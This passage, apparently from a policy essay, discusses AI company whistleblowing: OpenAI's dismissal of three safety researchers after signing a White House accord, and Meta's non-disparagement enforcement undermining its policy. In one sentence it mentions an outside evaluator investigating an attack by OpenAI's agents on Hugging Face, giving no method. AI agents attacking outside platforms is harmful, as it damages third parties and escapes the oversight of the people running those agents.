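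A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 bears on what employees are likely to believe. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article by three authors who support AI whistleblowers, criticises the company for dismissing three safety researchers two days after it signed the White House accord. One of the researchers had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

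OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny this and say they believe their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to protect confidential information, and people who work on safety can break its rules too.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed have reason to say less. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, as would an outside body that could review dismissals. It is unknown whether this dispute has discouraged anyone. Finding out would require counts of the concerns staff raised before and after it, preferably from a channel that OpenAI doesn't run.

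A good written policy may not be enough to get employees to report problems. In the Future of Life Institute's index, reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that bars someone from criticising Meta. The index doesn't measure how many problems went unreported because of this. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably give more weight to what happened to the last person who did than to the policy or the size of the reward.
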